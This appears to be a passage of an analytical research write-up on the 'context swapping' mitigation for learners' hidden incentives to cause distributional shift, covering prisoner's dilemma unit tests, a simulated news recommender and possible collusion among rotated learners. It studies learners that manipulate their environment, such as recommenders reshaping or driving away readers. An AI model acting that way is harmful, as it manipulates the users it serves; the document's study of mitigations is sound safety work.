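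The threshold also applies to the Q-learners, even though they compare their own actions and have no outer loop. For them, *r* is the share of cooperative actions that followed cooperation minus the share of defections that followed cooperation. In the balanced state worked out earlier, these shares were 94.7% and 44.7%, so *r* is 0.5, exactly the value at which both actions earn the same on average. When rotation makes the previous action another learner's, *r* drops to about zero and the estimate for defecting is higher by about 1/2.

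Krueger and colleagues' general description allows learners to move at any time step, so a learner could stay in one copy for several steps. A learner that stays for *k* steps follows itself on all but the first, which puts *r* at about (*k* − 1)/*k*. Staying for two steps brings *r* to about 1/2, and staying for three brings it to about 2/3, which is enough to pass the threshold and favour cooperation again. Moving at every step is therefore important in this test, at least for an outer loop that counts the rewards from the whole stay.

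### The link to Newcomb's problem

The unit test has the same rewards as the simplified Newcomb's problem, so the derivation of *r* also shows how rotation affects that problem. The derivation weights each reward by the probability of the copy's state *given* what the learner does, although the learner's present action cannot change that state.

In *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, Skyrms argues that this is the proper way to calculate expected fitness when encounters are correlated. He takes the method from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory values an act partly for what it indicates about the world. In Newcomb's problem, this reasoning favours taking one box, because doing so is evidence that the predictor has filled it, whereas reasoning only from what the act causes favours taking both.

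Rotation is like a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the box based on a prediction about a stranger instead of the player. The player's choice is then no evidence of what the box contains, so causal and evidential reasoning recommend the same thing, which is to take both boxes. The equivalent choice in the unit test is to defect.

### One defector among five, with rotation

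In an example from Krueger and colleagues, one of five cooperating learners switched to defection. Without rotation, defection spread to one more learner and then died out within six steps.

The table below repeats the example with rotation but otherwise the same rules. It is not in the paper, which works through only the case without rotation. Each entry shows the learner's action, D for defecting or C for cooperating, followed by the reward. Each learner enters the copy that the next-numbered learner has just left, and learner 5 enters the one that learner 1 has left. In the paper's example, learner 1 replaces learner 2 when several learners tie for last place, so the table settles every tie in favour of the lowest number.

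| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learner 3 | Learner 4 | Learner 5 | Copying after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, 1/2 | C, 0 | C, 0 | C, 0 | C, 0 | 1 replaces 2 |
| 2 | D, 1/2 | D, 1/2 | C, 0 | C, 0 | C, −1 | 1 replaces 5 |
| 3 | D, −1/2 | D, 1/2 | C, 0 | C, 0 | D, −1/2 | 2 replaces 1 |
| 4 | D, −1/2 | D, 1/2 | C, 0 | C, −1 | D, −1/2 | 2 replaces 4 |
| 5 | D, −1/2 | D, 1/2 | C, 0 | D, −1/2 | D, −1/2 | 2 replaces 1 |
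| 6 | D, −1/2 | D, 1/2 | C, −1 | D, −1/2 | D, −1/2 | 2 replaces 3 |

After step 6, all five learners defect. This run first differs from the earlier example at step 2. Without rotation, learner 1 returned to the copy it had spoiled and earned −1/2. With rotation, learner 5 enters that copy and earns −1, and PBT replaces learner 5 with a defector. Learner 1 enters a copy that learner 2 left in the better state and earns 1/2 again.

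Learner 2 then keeps the top reward from step 2 to step 6, because it always follows learner 3, the last cooperator. Without rotation, a learner that kept defecting could earn 1/2 only once.

The outcome does not depend on how ties are broken. As long as the population is mixed, some defector follows a cooperator and earns 1/2, the highest reward in the table, so PBT always copies a defector and the number of cooperators never rises. Whenever a step passes without converting a cooperator, the next step puts some cooperator in last place behind a defector, and PBT converts it. The takeover lasts four to seven steps, depending on the ties.

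The example also shows a limit of the assortment condition, which concerns averages. At step 3, both cooperators follow cooperators but only one of the three defectors does, so *r* = 2/3. The cooperators average 0 and the defectors −1/6, as the condition predicts, but PBT copies learner 2, a defector, because it selects the best individual. Something similar happens at step 5. In a small population, *r* can change considerably from one step to the next, and the few learners at the top and bottom of the ranking may not be typical cooperators or defectors.

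### When a learner returns to an old copy

Under the fixed cycle, a learner returns to each copy after exactly N steps. Whether it then benefits from its earlier action depends on how long the effects of that action last.

In both unit tests, a learner's effects on its environment last one step. The state records only the latest action or prediction, so the next learner overwrites what the previous one left. Even with two learners, none of a learner's own influence would remain when it returned to an environment. The condition that N should exceed T is therefore stricter than these tests require.

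It matters in environments with a longer memory, such as an audience that takes months to recover from losing some of its readers. Suppose an action improves a copy, and the improvement fades by a fixed percentage per step. A learner that stays in the copy collects the whole benefit, whereas a rotating learner collects only what remains on its return visits. If the improvement keeps a fraction λ of its value at each step, the rotating learner's share of the total benefit is

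λᴺ⁻¹(1 − λ)/(1 − λᴺ).

By this formula, which is not in the paper, a learner in a cycle of ten gets back about 6% of the benefit if the improvement fades by 10% per step, and almost 10% if it fades by 1% per step. In a cycle of 100, its share is close to zero at the 10% rate and about 0.6% at the 1% rate. If the improvement is permanent, each learner eventually gets an equal 1/N share of the total.

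The effect of an equal share depends on the outer loop. PBT ranks learners against each other, so a learner gains no advantage by giving up reward to produce a benefit that all of them share equally. An outer loop that adds up each learner's own rewards over a long period can still favour doing so. For example, suppose a learner in a cycle of ten gives up a reward of 1/2 to improve a copy permanently by 1 per visit. When it first returns to that copy, ten steps later, it gains 1, which is more than it gave up. An outer loop must sum rewards over at least eleven steps to include both the loss and the gain. The condition on N and T excludes this case.

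Making N larger than T only prevents a learner from returning to a copy before the next outer step. With N = 20 learners and an interval of T = 10, a learner returns to a copy after two outer steps. If PBT has not replaced the learner by then and the copy still carries its influence, that influence can raise the learner's reward and its later rankings. To prevent this, N has to be large compared with the time the effects take to fade, not just larger than T.

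### A fixed cycle or a random order

Krueger and colleagues used a fixed cycle, in which each learner always has the same successor. One could instead assign learners to copies at random at every step.

Random assignment does not guarantee how long a learner stays away from a copy. A learner has a 1/N chance of staying where it is, and the same chance of returning to a given copy at any later step. With 20 learners, it has about a 40% chance of returning to a particular copy within ten steps, and with 100 learners about a 10% chance. Under the fixed cycle, both chances are zero. The difference is small in the prisoner's dilemma test, where only an immediate return matters. The occasional steps on which a learner follows itself raise the average *r* from −1/(N − 1) to exactly zero, still far below 1/2.

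Random assignment helps because it separates neighbours. Under the fixed cycle, similar neighbours keep following each other for as long as their policies last. Suppose 50 constant cooperators occupy one half of a cycle of 100 and 50 constant defectors occupy the other half. Then only one cooperator follows a defector and only one defector follows a cooperator, so *r* = 0.96. The top 20 learners are that one defector and 19 cooperators, and the bottom 20 are that one cooperator and 19 defectors. If PBT copies the top 20 over the bottom 20, the number of cooperators rises from 50 to about 68.

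If the same 100 learners enter copies at random, about 25 defectors follow cooperators and about 25 cooperators follow defectors. The top 20 are then all defectors and the bottom 20 are all cooperators, so the number of cooperators falls to 30.

Such a neat division is unlikely to arise by chance, because the learners start with random policies and PBT puts each new copy in a low-ranking learner's position, which may be far from the original. But a fixed cycle doesn't break up groups of similar neighbours once they form.

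In the fixed cycle, every learner at step *t* is *t* places past its starting point. A compromise is to use the same N shifts in a new random order in each round of N steps. Each learner would still visit every copy once per round, but its successor would vary from step to step. A learner might return to a copy soon after a new round began, so each interval between outer steps would have to fall within a single round.

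## How much did it reduce the behaviour in the simple tests?

Rotation reduced the unwanted behaviour to what Krueger and colleagues call "near-baseline levels" in both unit tests. The baseline is how the same learners behave without an outer loop. In one setting of the prisoner's dilemma test, however, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

| Test | Training | Without rotation | With rotation |
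|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | PBT | Learners often keep a high prediction for *y*₂ | Near baseline |
| Prisoner's dilemma | PBT | Learners often cooperate more than they defect | Near baseline, but up to 20% cooperation with 10 learners and T = 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | REINFORCE as outer loop | Cooperation appears when T is above 1 | Near baseline |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Q-learning, special start | 10 of 30 runs end mostly in cooperation | No run does |

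Krueger and colleagues show most of these results as curves and give numbers only for Q-learning and the 20% exception. Cooperation "near baseline" can still be above zero, because learners in the prisoner's dilemma start out cooperating about half the time and REINFORCE lowers that gradually. By a calculation that is not in the paper and ignores chance, a learner that starts at 50% still cooperates about a quarter of the time after 1,000 steps if its learning rate is 0.01, the lowest starting value, and about 2% of the time if it is 0.1.

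### Rotation under an outer loop

In the supervised test, rotation seems to work mainly by removing the advantage PBT gave to high predictions. Suppose σ² = 1, and one learner keeps its prediction for *y*₂ just above 0.5 while another predicts zero. Without rotation, the high predictor has the lower loss on about 66% of steps, because its *y*₁ never varies. With rotation, each learner starts from the state another learner left, and the high predictor has the lower loss on slightly less than half of steps.

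These percentages, which are not in the paper, suggest that PBT under rotation selects only weakly against high predictions. Most of the reduction has to come from the inner loop. At the rate of 0.2% per step worked out earlier, the inner loop lowers a prediction of 0.6 to about 0.08 in 1,000 steps, the length of the runs that Krueger and colleagues plot for this test.

In the prisoner's dilemma, rotation also makes the outer loop push towards defection. It reduced cooperation with three different training methods, including REINFORCE as an outer loop and Q-learning. REINFORCE can reveal the incentive only through its longer horizon, and Q-learning only through the correlation between a learner's habits and the state it finds, so rotation can evidently counter either mechanism when it acts alone.

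Krueger and colleagues also ran PBT with rotation at other values of β, the immediate gain from cooperating. Under rotation, a learner's own gain from cooperating is only β, so it should defect at β = −1/2 and cooperate at β = 1/2. Rotation has nothing to prevent at β = 1/2, because the learner cooperates for the immediate gain.

### Why it also works on Q-learning

The Q-learners fail because their current action is correlated with their previous one. They don't lose by helping a rival, since no outer loop ranks them against each other.

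Rotation breaks this link because another learner sets the state. If that learner cooperated with probability *q*, whatever the present learner does, then cooperating earns *q* − 1 on average and defecting earns *q* − 1/2. Defecting is better by 1/2 at every value of *q*, so even a learner surrounded by cooperators learns to defect.

The difference appears early in training. In the special start, each learner has one invented memory of earning −1/2 by defecting. If its first two real defections each follow a cooperation and earn 1/2, its estimate for defecting rises to 1/6. Cooperating never earns more than 0, so the learner now favours defection.

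Without rotation, the learner's next two defections follow its own defections and earn −1/2 each. The estimate drops to −0.1, so the learner will often return to cooperating. With rotation, the next two defections follow other learners' actions, which at this stage are mostly cooperative. If both earn 1/2, the estimate rises to 0.3 and the learner keeps defecting.

This explanation, which again goes beyond the paper, assumes that learners don't all change their habits at the same time. If they all switched between cooperation and defection together, each would still tend to cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection, and rotation would make little difference. The learners start alike, but they explore at random, so their habits probably soon begin to change at different times.

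Krueger and colleagues report a 100% success rate for Q-learning with rotation but do not state the number of runs. If it was again 30 and the true failure rate was still one in three, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 1 in 190,000, so luck is a poor explanation for the improvement. But 30 runs without a failure could not rule out a failure rate of several per cent. At a true rate of 9.5%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 30 runs.

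### The 20% exception

The exception occurred with 10 learners and T = 1. A learner fails the test only if it cooperates more than it defects, so 20% cooperation still counts as a pass. But it is well above what one would expect if rotation completely removed the incentive and training then ran to convergence.

Learners returning to their old copies can't be the cause, because N is well above T and other learners have overwritten whatever the returning learners left. Krueger and colleagues call the exception interesting but do not explain it. The two explanations below are not from their paper.

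One possibility is that clones of a successful cooperator end up next to each other. Under the fixed cycle, they would keep passing the benefit of cooperating to each other, and cooperators earn more than defectors on average if the assortment *r* is above 1/2. For a single unbroken block of *k* constant cooperators among N learners,

*r* = 1 − 1/*k* − 1/(N − *k*).

With 10 learners, *r* exceeds 1/2 when the block contains three to seven cooperators. Such a block can arise by chance in a small population. If five of the ten learners cooperate and their positions are random, the cooperators form a single block about 4% of the time. In a population of 100 with 50 cooperators, *r* exceeds 1/2 only if the cooperators form at most 12 blocks. A random arrangement produces about 25 blocks and almost never 12 or fewer.

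But a higher average reward does not guarantee that PBT will copy cooperators. With ten learners, PBT replaces the worst two with copies of the best two. If the cooperators form one block, the best two are the defector that follows the block's last cooperator and one of the cooperators inside the block. The worst two are the cooperator that follows a defector and one of the other defectors, so copying leaves the number of cooperators unchanged on average. If the cooperators form two or more blocks, the best two are both defectors and the worst two are both cooperators, so the number of cooperators falls by two. Placing clones next to each other could delay the spread of defection, but it would hardly sustain cooperation indefinitely.

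The other possibility is that training stalls before the learners reach steady defection. If PBT multiplies each learning rate by 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability at every outer step, one increase and one decrease together leave 96% of the original rate (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). A typical learning rate then halves about every 34 outer steps, unless selection favours higher rates.

At T = 1, the learning rate halves every 34 training steps, so all of a learner's remaining updates would add up to roughly 50 steps at the original rate. If a learner starts at 50% cooperation with a learning rate of 0.1, its cooperation would fall to about a third and then barely change. At T = 10, the inner loop makes ten times as many updates before each halving, and the same learner's cooperation would fall to about 5%.

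If the inner loop stalls, the final level of cooperation depends mostly on which of the original learners PBT copies. Under rotation, PBT tends to copy the least cooperative one, which typically starts at about 18% cooperation in a population of 10, 8% in a population of 100 and 4% in a population of 1,000. Small populations also lose variety sooner, which leaves PBT with few differences to select on. Even if rankings were pure chance, the descendants of one learner would take over a population of 10 within a few dozen outer steps, compared with several hundred for a population of 100.

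This explanation fits the pattern better than the clone explanation does, because it predicts leftover cooperation in small populations with short intervals, at about the level observed. However, it relies on assumed perturbation factors and approximate arithmetic. Two changes to the experiment could help distinguish the explanations. Moving learners in a random order would break up adjacent clones, and fixing the learning rates would keep the inner loop from stalling. If stalling is the cause, the exception is a side effect of PBT and gives little reason to doubt rotation.

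### How strong the evidence is

The comparison is a good one because Krueger and colleagues changed where the learners went but kept the rewards and learning rules the same. Learners had already failed the test in the same environments without rotation, so a pass with rotation can't simply mean that they were too weak to exploit the incentive.

The learners, however, are very simple. In the prisoner's dilemma test under PBT, each policy is a single number, so it can't depend on the state, the learner's position in the cycle or anything that happened earlier. In the supervised test, the learner adjusts only two numbers. These experiments therefore can't show how rotation affects a learner that can recognise its situation and adapt to it.

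The environments also suit rotation unusually well. A learner's influence lasts only one step, so the tests could not have shown whether rotation works when some of that influence remains until the learner returns. Every copy follows the same rules throughout, and defecting is always the best immediate action, so a learner has nothing new to learn when it moves. Rotation failed in the news recommender, where the copies became different from one another.

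### Later versions and replication

All the published results come from one group. In the abstract of the 2019 workshop version, Krueger and colleagues say that they "propose and validate a mitigation strategy". According to the 2020 abstract, PBT and Q-learning pass the unit tests when combined with it. The abstract of a later version, *Revealing the Incentive to Cause Distributional Shift*, no longer mentions a mitigation. The group may have come to doubt the technique, but they may equally have decided to concentrate on how training reveals the incentive, as the new title suggests. The omission is not evidence that the earlier results were wrong.

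Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has published code that replicates parts of the prisoner's dilemma experiment. Nobody outside the original group seems to have published a replication of the results with rotation, although the unit tests are small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

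## Why did it fail in the simulated news recommender, and what does rotation cost a learner?

In the simulated news recommender, rotation had no clear effect on how much the audience shifted under PBT, and without PBT it made the recommenders learn worse. Krueger and colleagues think the copies of the environment had grown too different for the same behaviour to suit them all. That is a good explanation of the worse learning, but it doesn't explain why the shift continued. Much of the shift probably never depended on the incentive that rotation is meant to remove.

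### How the simulated audience changes

The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each type of user has a loyalty score *g*, which determines how often users of that type turn up, and ten interest scores *W*, one for each type of article. At every time step:

1. A user arrives. The chance that the user belongs to type *x* is e^*g*(*x*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all ten types.
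2. The recommender sees the user's type and puts one type of article, *ŷ*, in the top position.
3. The user clicks an article. The user's interests set the odds of each click in the same way that the loyalties set the odds of each arrival.
4. The recommender trains on the click, and the loyalty and interests of that type of user change.

The changes follow two rules:

*g*(*x*) ← *g*(*x*) + α₁ × *W*(*x*, *ŷ*), with α₁ = 0.03

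The simulation updates *W*(*x*, *ŷ*) ← *W*(*x*, *ŷ*) + α₂, with α₂ = 0.003, then rescales the type's ten interests so that their squares sum to 1.

Under the loyalty rule, users return more often after seeing something they like. If a user's interest in the top article is 0.5, the loyalty of that user type rises by 0.015, which raises its odds of appearing next time by about 1.5%. Negative interest lowers loyalty. This produces covariate shift, a change in who the users are.

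Under the interest rule, users come to like whatever the recommender shows them, even if they did not click it, and the rescaling makes them like everything else a little less. This change in what the same users want is called concept shift. For example, if a type of user starts out equally interested in all ten types of article, with every score at 0.32, 100 recommendations of one type raise its score to about 0.56 (this calculation is not in the paper).

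Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders in 20 copies of the simulation, each starting with the same user loyalties and interests. Each recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks and chose the top article at random according to its predicted probabilities. This inner loop did not reward a recommender for the later state of its audience. When added, population-based training (PBT) ranked the recommenders by accuracy every ten steps and copied the best ones without tuning any settings. They ran 20 trials and used the same random seeds with and without PBT.

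### The shift without rotation

Covariate shift has a standard measure, the KL divergence between the current and initial mix of users:

sum over all types of *p* × ln(*p*/*p*₀),

where *p* is a type's current share of the audience and *p*₀ its initial share. The result is zero if the mix has not changed, and about 2.3 if an evenly mixed audience of ten types has shrunk to one. For concept shift, Krueger and colleagues used the cosine distance between a type's initial and current interests, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of scores. In the example of 100 identical recommendations, it comes to about 0.04.

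PBT made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and made the interests change more overall. The audience typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps. The pattern held in other settings as long as the initial mix was roughly even and α₁ was larger than α₂. Krueger and colleagues conjecture that interests must change smoothly enough for the outer loop to exploit the shift.

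Faster learning could explain some of this, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the shift at equal accuracy. Recommenders trained with PBT caused less shift than the others below 60% accuracy and more above it. They take this as a sign that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive that PBT reveals.

That comparison averages over all time steps, but shift builds up over time, so some of the difference could reflect timing. A recommender that passes through low accuracies quickly has had little time to change its audience, which may be why PBT looks better there. One that reaches high accuracy early may then spend longer at that level while its audience keeps changing.

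The accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile with the published equations. If a user type's squared interests sum to 1, its favourite article can get at most about 24% of that type's clicks, so no recommender could predict 60% of them correctly. The code probably made users choose more predictably than the printed rule does, or measured accuracy in some other way. Comparisons between training methods can still be sound, since they used the same simulation, but the printed equations shouldn't be used to interpret the 60% threshold.

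### What rotation changed

With PBT, rotation did not appear to significantly affect the speed or extent of the shift. Its main effect was to hamper learning in the runs without PBT.

Krueger and colleagues ran this experiment for completeness and did not expect context swapping to work. They believed it was unsuitable for this environment because the best behaviour may differ between copies of the environment once they have diverged, but they report no separate test of this explanation.

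The simulation's rules suggest two ways that divergence could hamper learning. First, each copy's audience tends to shrink to one type of user, and chance largely decides which. A recommender that stays in its copy eventually needs to predict only that type. If every type is equally likely to take over, 20 copies will together retain almost nine of the ten types on average, and a rotated recommender has to keep predicting all of these. It gets one click per step, the same as a recommender that stays put, so it has much less data about each type.

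The other concerns what users want. Suppose users of type 3 have come to prefer sport in one copy and politics in another. The recommender's input is "type 3" in both cases and doesn't identify the copy, so it can't give both groups the right article. Krueger and colleagues make the related point that concept shift changes the task more radically. A recommender can adapt to a new mix of users by becoming accurate on more types, but new interests make its old predictions wrong.

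Rotation may also limit this second problem. Every copy is paired with the same 20 recommenders in turn, so users of the same type see a similar mix of articles in every copy. Measuring how far their tastes diverge under rotation would be the most direct check on the explanation.

### Why the shift continued

Divergence between copies explains a loss of accuracy, but does not by itself explain why the shift under PBT stayed as large as before. The three possible reasons below go beyond the paper, although one builds on a remark in it.

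In the simulated news recommender, shift happens "by construction". Every recommendation increases a user's interest in the article shown, and every visit changes a loyalty score, whatever the recommender has learned. Rotation can remove only the shift that comes from a learner pursuing an incentive.

Rotation would then still have at least the extra shift under PBT to remove, but accuracy also speeds up the shift. Suppose one type makes up 20% of an audience and the other nine share the rest equally. If the recommender always shows users articles in which their interest is close to 1, the larger type gains loyalty on about 20 of the next 100 visits and each of the others on about nine, so the larger type's share grows to roughly 26%. If the recommender shows articles in which users' interest is only 0.25, the share grows to about 21%. The better recommender changes its audience more, though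 neither sacrifices anything to do so.

PBT makes recommenders accurate sooner, and rotation reportedly harmed learning mainly without PBT. A possible explanation that fits both results is that PBT still made recommenders accurate quickly under rotation, which would still speed up the shift whether or not they had an incentive to cause it.

In the prisoner's dilemma test, the unwanted action lowered the learner's immediate reward. In the recommender, showing users their favourite article is usually the right choice for the present step and also makes them most loyal. The cost in Hamilton's rule is therefore zero or negative, so the behaviour spreads even when the assortment *r* is zero. Rotation lowers *r* but can't raise this cost. It would still discourage a recommender from driving restless readers away with articles they dislike, since this loses clicks now. The total shift doesn't measure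 how much of that happened.

*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) notes that some researchers had argued for making recommenders myopic to avoid manipulation, but that even myopic recommenders can cause systematic and undesirable changes in preferences. It proposes estimating these changes and penalising them directly, instead of hiding the incentive to cause them.

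Another possible reason is that each of the 20 recommenders passes through every copy, so the shift eventually helps them all equally. An equal benefit does not change their ranking, so PBT would select neither for nor against shift. Between two rankings, however, a recommender visits only ten of the 20 copies, so its rank depends partly on whether it happened to visit easy ones. This makes the ranking noisier but does not favour the recommenders that made those copies easy.

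The remaining possibility is that influence lasts until a recommender returns 20 steps later, since loyalty does not fade under the loyalty rule. The influence can also grow, because a type with more loyalty visits more often and so gains more loyalty. Near an even mix, this enlarges a small advantage by up to about 6% over 20 steps. But a returning recommender gets only about 5% of the benefit, which seems much too little to have kept the shift under PBT as large as before.

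A control experiment could separate these possibilities by replacing the learners with fixed recommenders of the same accuracy, which cannot respond to any incentive, and measuring how much the audience shifts. Only shift beyond that amount would be evidence that the learners were exploiting the incentive, and only that excess could show whether rotation works. Running the simulation with 100 copies instead of 20 would test the effect of recommenders returning to copies they had already influenced, because each would then receive only about 1% of a lasting benefit.

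### Forgetting and averaging

The recommender is an example of non-stationarity, in which a learner's task changes over time, so what it learned earlier may no longer be right. Rotation causes this because the learner moves between copies of the environment that may differ, and because other learners change each copy while it is away. Those changes would happen even if all the copies started out identical and followed the same rules, since the other learners keep changing their behaviour.

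How much this matters depends on how fast the learner adapts compared with how often it moves. For example, two copies might have readers of the same type who click on sport 70% of the time and politics 30% in one copy, with the figures reversed in the other. A recommender estimates sport's popularity, moves the estimate 1% of the way towards each new click, and recommends whichever subject seems more popular. If it stays in either copy, it is right 70% of the time.

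If the learner changes copies at every step, its estimate stays close to 50%, the average of the two copies. It is then right only about half the time, even though each group of readers is fairly predictable. More training would not help, because its data reflect that average.

If the learner stays in each copy for 1,000 steps at a time, it learns that copy properly and forgets the other. When it moves, its estimate still suits the old copy, so it recommends the less popular subject and is right 30% of the time. It needs about 70 steps to correct this. Its accuracy over the whole stay is about 67%, but it drops in the same way after every move.

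Forgetting and averaging both reduce accuracy, but they are different problems. Forgetting means that the learner has lost knowledge that is still correct, which a better memory can solve. Averaging happens when the correct answers in two copies conflict and the learner has no information about which copy it is in. Only providing that information can solve it.

Researchers have measured forgetting in federated learning, in which many devices or institutions, known as clients, train models on their own data and share the models instead of the data. In *C2FL*, Domini, Aguzzi and colleagues (2026) simulated a case that closely resembles rotation. Ten of their 50 devices cycled through four regions, training for 30 rounds in each. The devices learned to recognise handwritten characters, and each region supplied a different selection. Under ordinary training, a moving device was accurate only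 on the region it was in, and its accuracy on the previous region fell sharply after each move.

Their main remedy was replay, in which a device keeps examples from earlier regions and trains on them alongside new ones. This largely preserved its accuracy on the regions it had left. Replay suits that task because a handwritten letter has the same correct label everywhere, so old examples don't contradict new ones. In the sport and politics example, old clicks would contradict new ones, and a recommender that replayed clicks from both copies would again learn the average of the two.

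Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SFedKD*, tested training in which clients pass a single model from one to the next. They divided a set of images in ten classes among 100 clients, each of which held only two classes. When they split the images of each class fairly evenly between the clients that held it, the final model classified 65.4% of test images correctly. With a much more uneven split, this fell to 54.7%. In separate runs, they tested each model on the previous client's data after the next client had trained it, and found that it quickly lost what it had just learned. *Learning Critically* (2025) reports a similar loss when clients train in parallel. In most rounds, the shared model became considerably less accurate after a client trained it on its own data.

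Moving a model between unlike datasets can still work better than a standard method that trains separate models in parallel and averages them. In the same experiment by Xu and colleagues, the averaging method reached only 54.2% with the even split and 32.5% with the uneven one. On a harder set of images with 100 classes, the two methods were about equal. This comparison is relevant when the goal is one model that works everywhere. A company that wants each recommender to suit its own audience would instead compare a rotated recommender with one that stayed with the same audience, and rotation would look worse.

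Rotation can even help when a model moves between similar environments. Kamp, Fischer and Vreeken (2021), in *Federated Learning from Small Datasets*, gave 441 clients two examples each, all from the same distribution. They moved every model to a random client after each round and combined the models every tenth round. After 500 rounds, accuracy was 77%, as good as training one model on all the data. Combining the models without moving them gave 65%. A model can learn little about a distribution from two examples, and moving let each model learn from many more. Context swapping should offer the same advantage if its copies differ only by chance.

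None of these experiments includes the other source of non-stationarity, because their models do not change the data they later receive. In the news simulation, 19 other recommenders visit a copy before a given one returns. If the audience is all of one type and all 19 show it the same article, the audience's interest in that article rises by at most just under 0.06. This change is small for one cycle, but after several cycles even a recommender with a perfect memory of its last visit could be out of date.

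### What the remedies give back

A company could slow the rotation, tell each learner which copy it is in, or keep the copies alike. Each makes learning easier, but some also let a learner benefit partly from its own influence again.

Slower rotation has the most obvious drawback. The table below, which is not from the paper, extends the example with two copies and ignores random fluctuations. The last two columns show how much of the benefit of changing a copy the learner collects before leaving, assuming it is equally likely to make the change at any step of its stay.

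| Steps per stay | Accuracy | Benefit collected if it lasts one step | Benefit collected if it fades by 1% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | about 50% | 90% | 4% |
| 100 | about 55% | 99% | 37% |
| 1,000 | about 67% | 99.9% | 90% |
| Never moves | 70% | 100% | 100% |

With stays of ten steps, the learner gains almost no accuracy but already collects 90% of a benefit that lasts one step, well above the 50% at which cooperation becomes worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma test. If the influence fades slowly, moderate stays return little of its benefit, but stays long enough to restore most of the accuracy still return most of it. A learner that adapted faster could use shorter stays, so the trade-off depends on how quickly it learns compared with how quickly it benefits from its influence.

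A learner that is told which copy it is in can keep a separate estimate for each copy instead of averaging across them, and reach 70% in both. With 20 copies, however, each estimate would receive only a twentieth of the clicks, so correcting a wrong estimate would take about 1,400 steps instead of the roughly 70 above.

A label naming the copy also lets the learner form a separate habit in each one, and the learner encounters the effects of that habit whenever it returns. For example, if a recommender always shows sport in copy 3, it will find readers there somewhat keener on sport, partly because of its own recommendations. This restores some of the correlation between a learner's habits and the state it finds. The learner encounters none of its own influence if that influence fades before it returns. If the influence is permanent, the learner encounters about one twentieth of it with 20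 copies, and half with two. Giving the recommender a description of readers' current interests instead of the copy's label would avoid some of this. The recommender could then treat similar audiences alike across copies, and would not have to learn each copy from the beginning.

Even with a label, a neural network can forget what it learned earlier. In *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments*, Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to cross a grid of nine cells in as few steps as possible. A trap in the central cell was active only in some periods, and the agent could observe whether it was active. The agent learned the short route through the centre while the trap was inactive, then forgot it almost immediately once the trap became active. When the trap was deactivated 12,000 training rounds later, the agent took about 2,000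 rounds to recover. A version that stored its policy as a table, with a separate row for each combination of position and trap state, did not forget. Training the neural network in one situation also changed its behaviour in the other.

Hamadanian and colleagues reduced this forgetting by storing past situations and preventing the policy from changing much in those clearly different from the current one. In simulated control tasks with 8 to 20 million steps, storing only 500 situations was enough. Their method assumes that the agent can observe the changing conditions and that its actions don't affect them. Context swapping breaks the second assumption by design. If other recommenders have since changed the tastes of a copy's readers, holding the policy steady preserves behaviour that suited their old tastes. The method seems more useful for remembering which users like what than for adapting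 to a real change in their tastes.

Keeping the copies alike deals with the cause of both problems. A company can't reset real readers, but in a simulation one could reset all the copies to the same starting state at regular intervals. Resetting doesn't restore the unwanted incentive, and it erases influence that would otherwise last until a learner returned. However, the recommenders would never train on audiences that have been changing for a long time, so they may do badly once such audiences appear.

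Another way to keep copies alike is to average their states, for instance by giving every copy the mean loyalty and interest scores after each step. This breaks the condition that copies must not influence each other. Suppose a learner gives up a reward of 1/2 to improve one of 20 copies permanently by 1 per visit. Under ordinary rotation, it gains nothing from this for 20 steps. With averaging, every copy improves by 0.05, so the learner gains 0.05 at each later step, and after 11 of them it has gained more than it gave up. An outer loop that sums rewards over 12 steps would therefore favour this behaviour, even before the learner returns to the copy it improved. PBT would still disfavour it, since every rival gains the same 0.05.

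## Could the rotated learners come to serve one another?

Rotation keeps a learner from benefiting from its own influence, but another learner still benefits. If all 20 recommenders in a rotation drive away restless readers, each one keeps moving to audiences that are easy to predict, and they all score higher than if none had driven readers away. One objection to context swapping is that it gives the learners a shared incentive to change the environments for one another.

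In the prisoner's dilemma test, rotated learners all earn more if all cooperate than if all defect, but each earns 1/2 more by defecting, whatever the others do. Rotation has turned one learner's trade-off between present and future into a social dilemma among N learners, and groups sometimes solve such dilemmas.

### Learners trained on present reward

Myopic learners ranked by population-based training (PBT) are unlikely to learn to help one another. As Krueger and colleagues point out, a learner that helps its successor loses ground to a rival. A benefit shared by all the learners doesn't make up for this, because the ranking depends only on differences between them. Cooperators can still rank higher if they follow other cooperators often enough (an assortment above 1/2), for instance when clones are adjacent in a fixed cycle.

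Rotated learners could come to serve one another if something selects between whole populations. Developers often run the same training several times with different settings and keep the run with the best average score. In the prisoner's dilemma test, a run with 40% cooperation averages −0.30 per step and a run with 10% averages −0.45, so the developer keeps the first, even though the least cooperative learners did best within each run.

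Such comparisons happen once per run, whereas PBT may rank the learners hundreds of times during that run. Their main danger is probably that they could weaken the rotation. A developer who tunes the length of each stay for the best average score may find that three steps per copy score higher than one, because longer stays let cooperation return. Rewarding each learner for the whole population's score or running one model in every copy would have a similar effect.

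### Learners trained on later rewards

A learner whose training counts later rewards could have another reason to cooperate. When two players meet repeatedly, each can punish a defection by defecting later, and this threat can keep both cooperating. Rotation seems to remove the threat, because a learner that finds a spoiled copy may not know which learner spoiled it and may never prepare a copy for that learner.

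Economists have studied the same difficulty in large groups whose members meet at random and can't recognise one another. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) gives an example in which a community sustains cooperation even though each member knows only their own experience. Pei's *Lecture 16* (2023) explains the strategy. Everyone starts by cooperating, but a player who defects, or whose partner defects, defects against everyone from then on. One defection therefore spreads through the group until it reaches the player who started it. If players are patient enough, the later loss outweighs the immediate gain from defecting.

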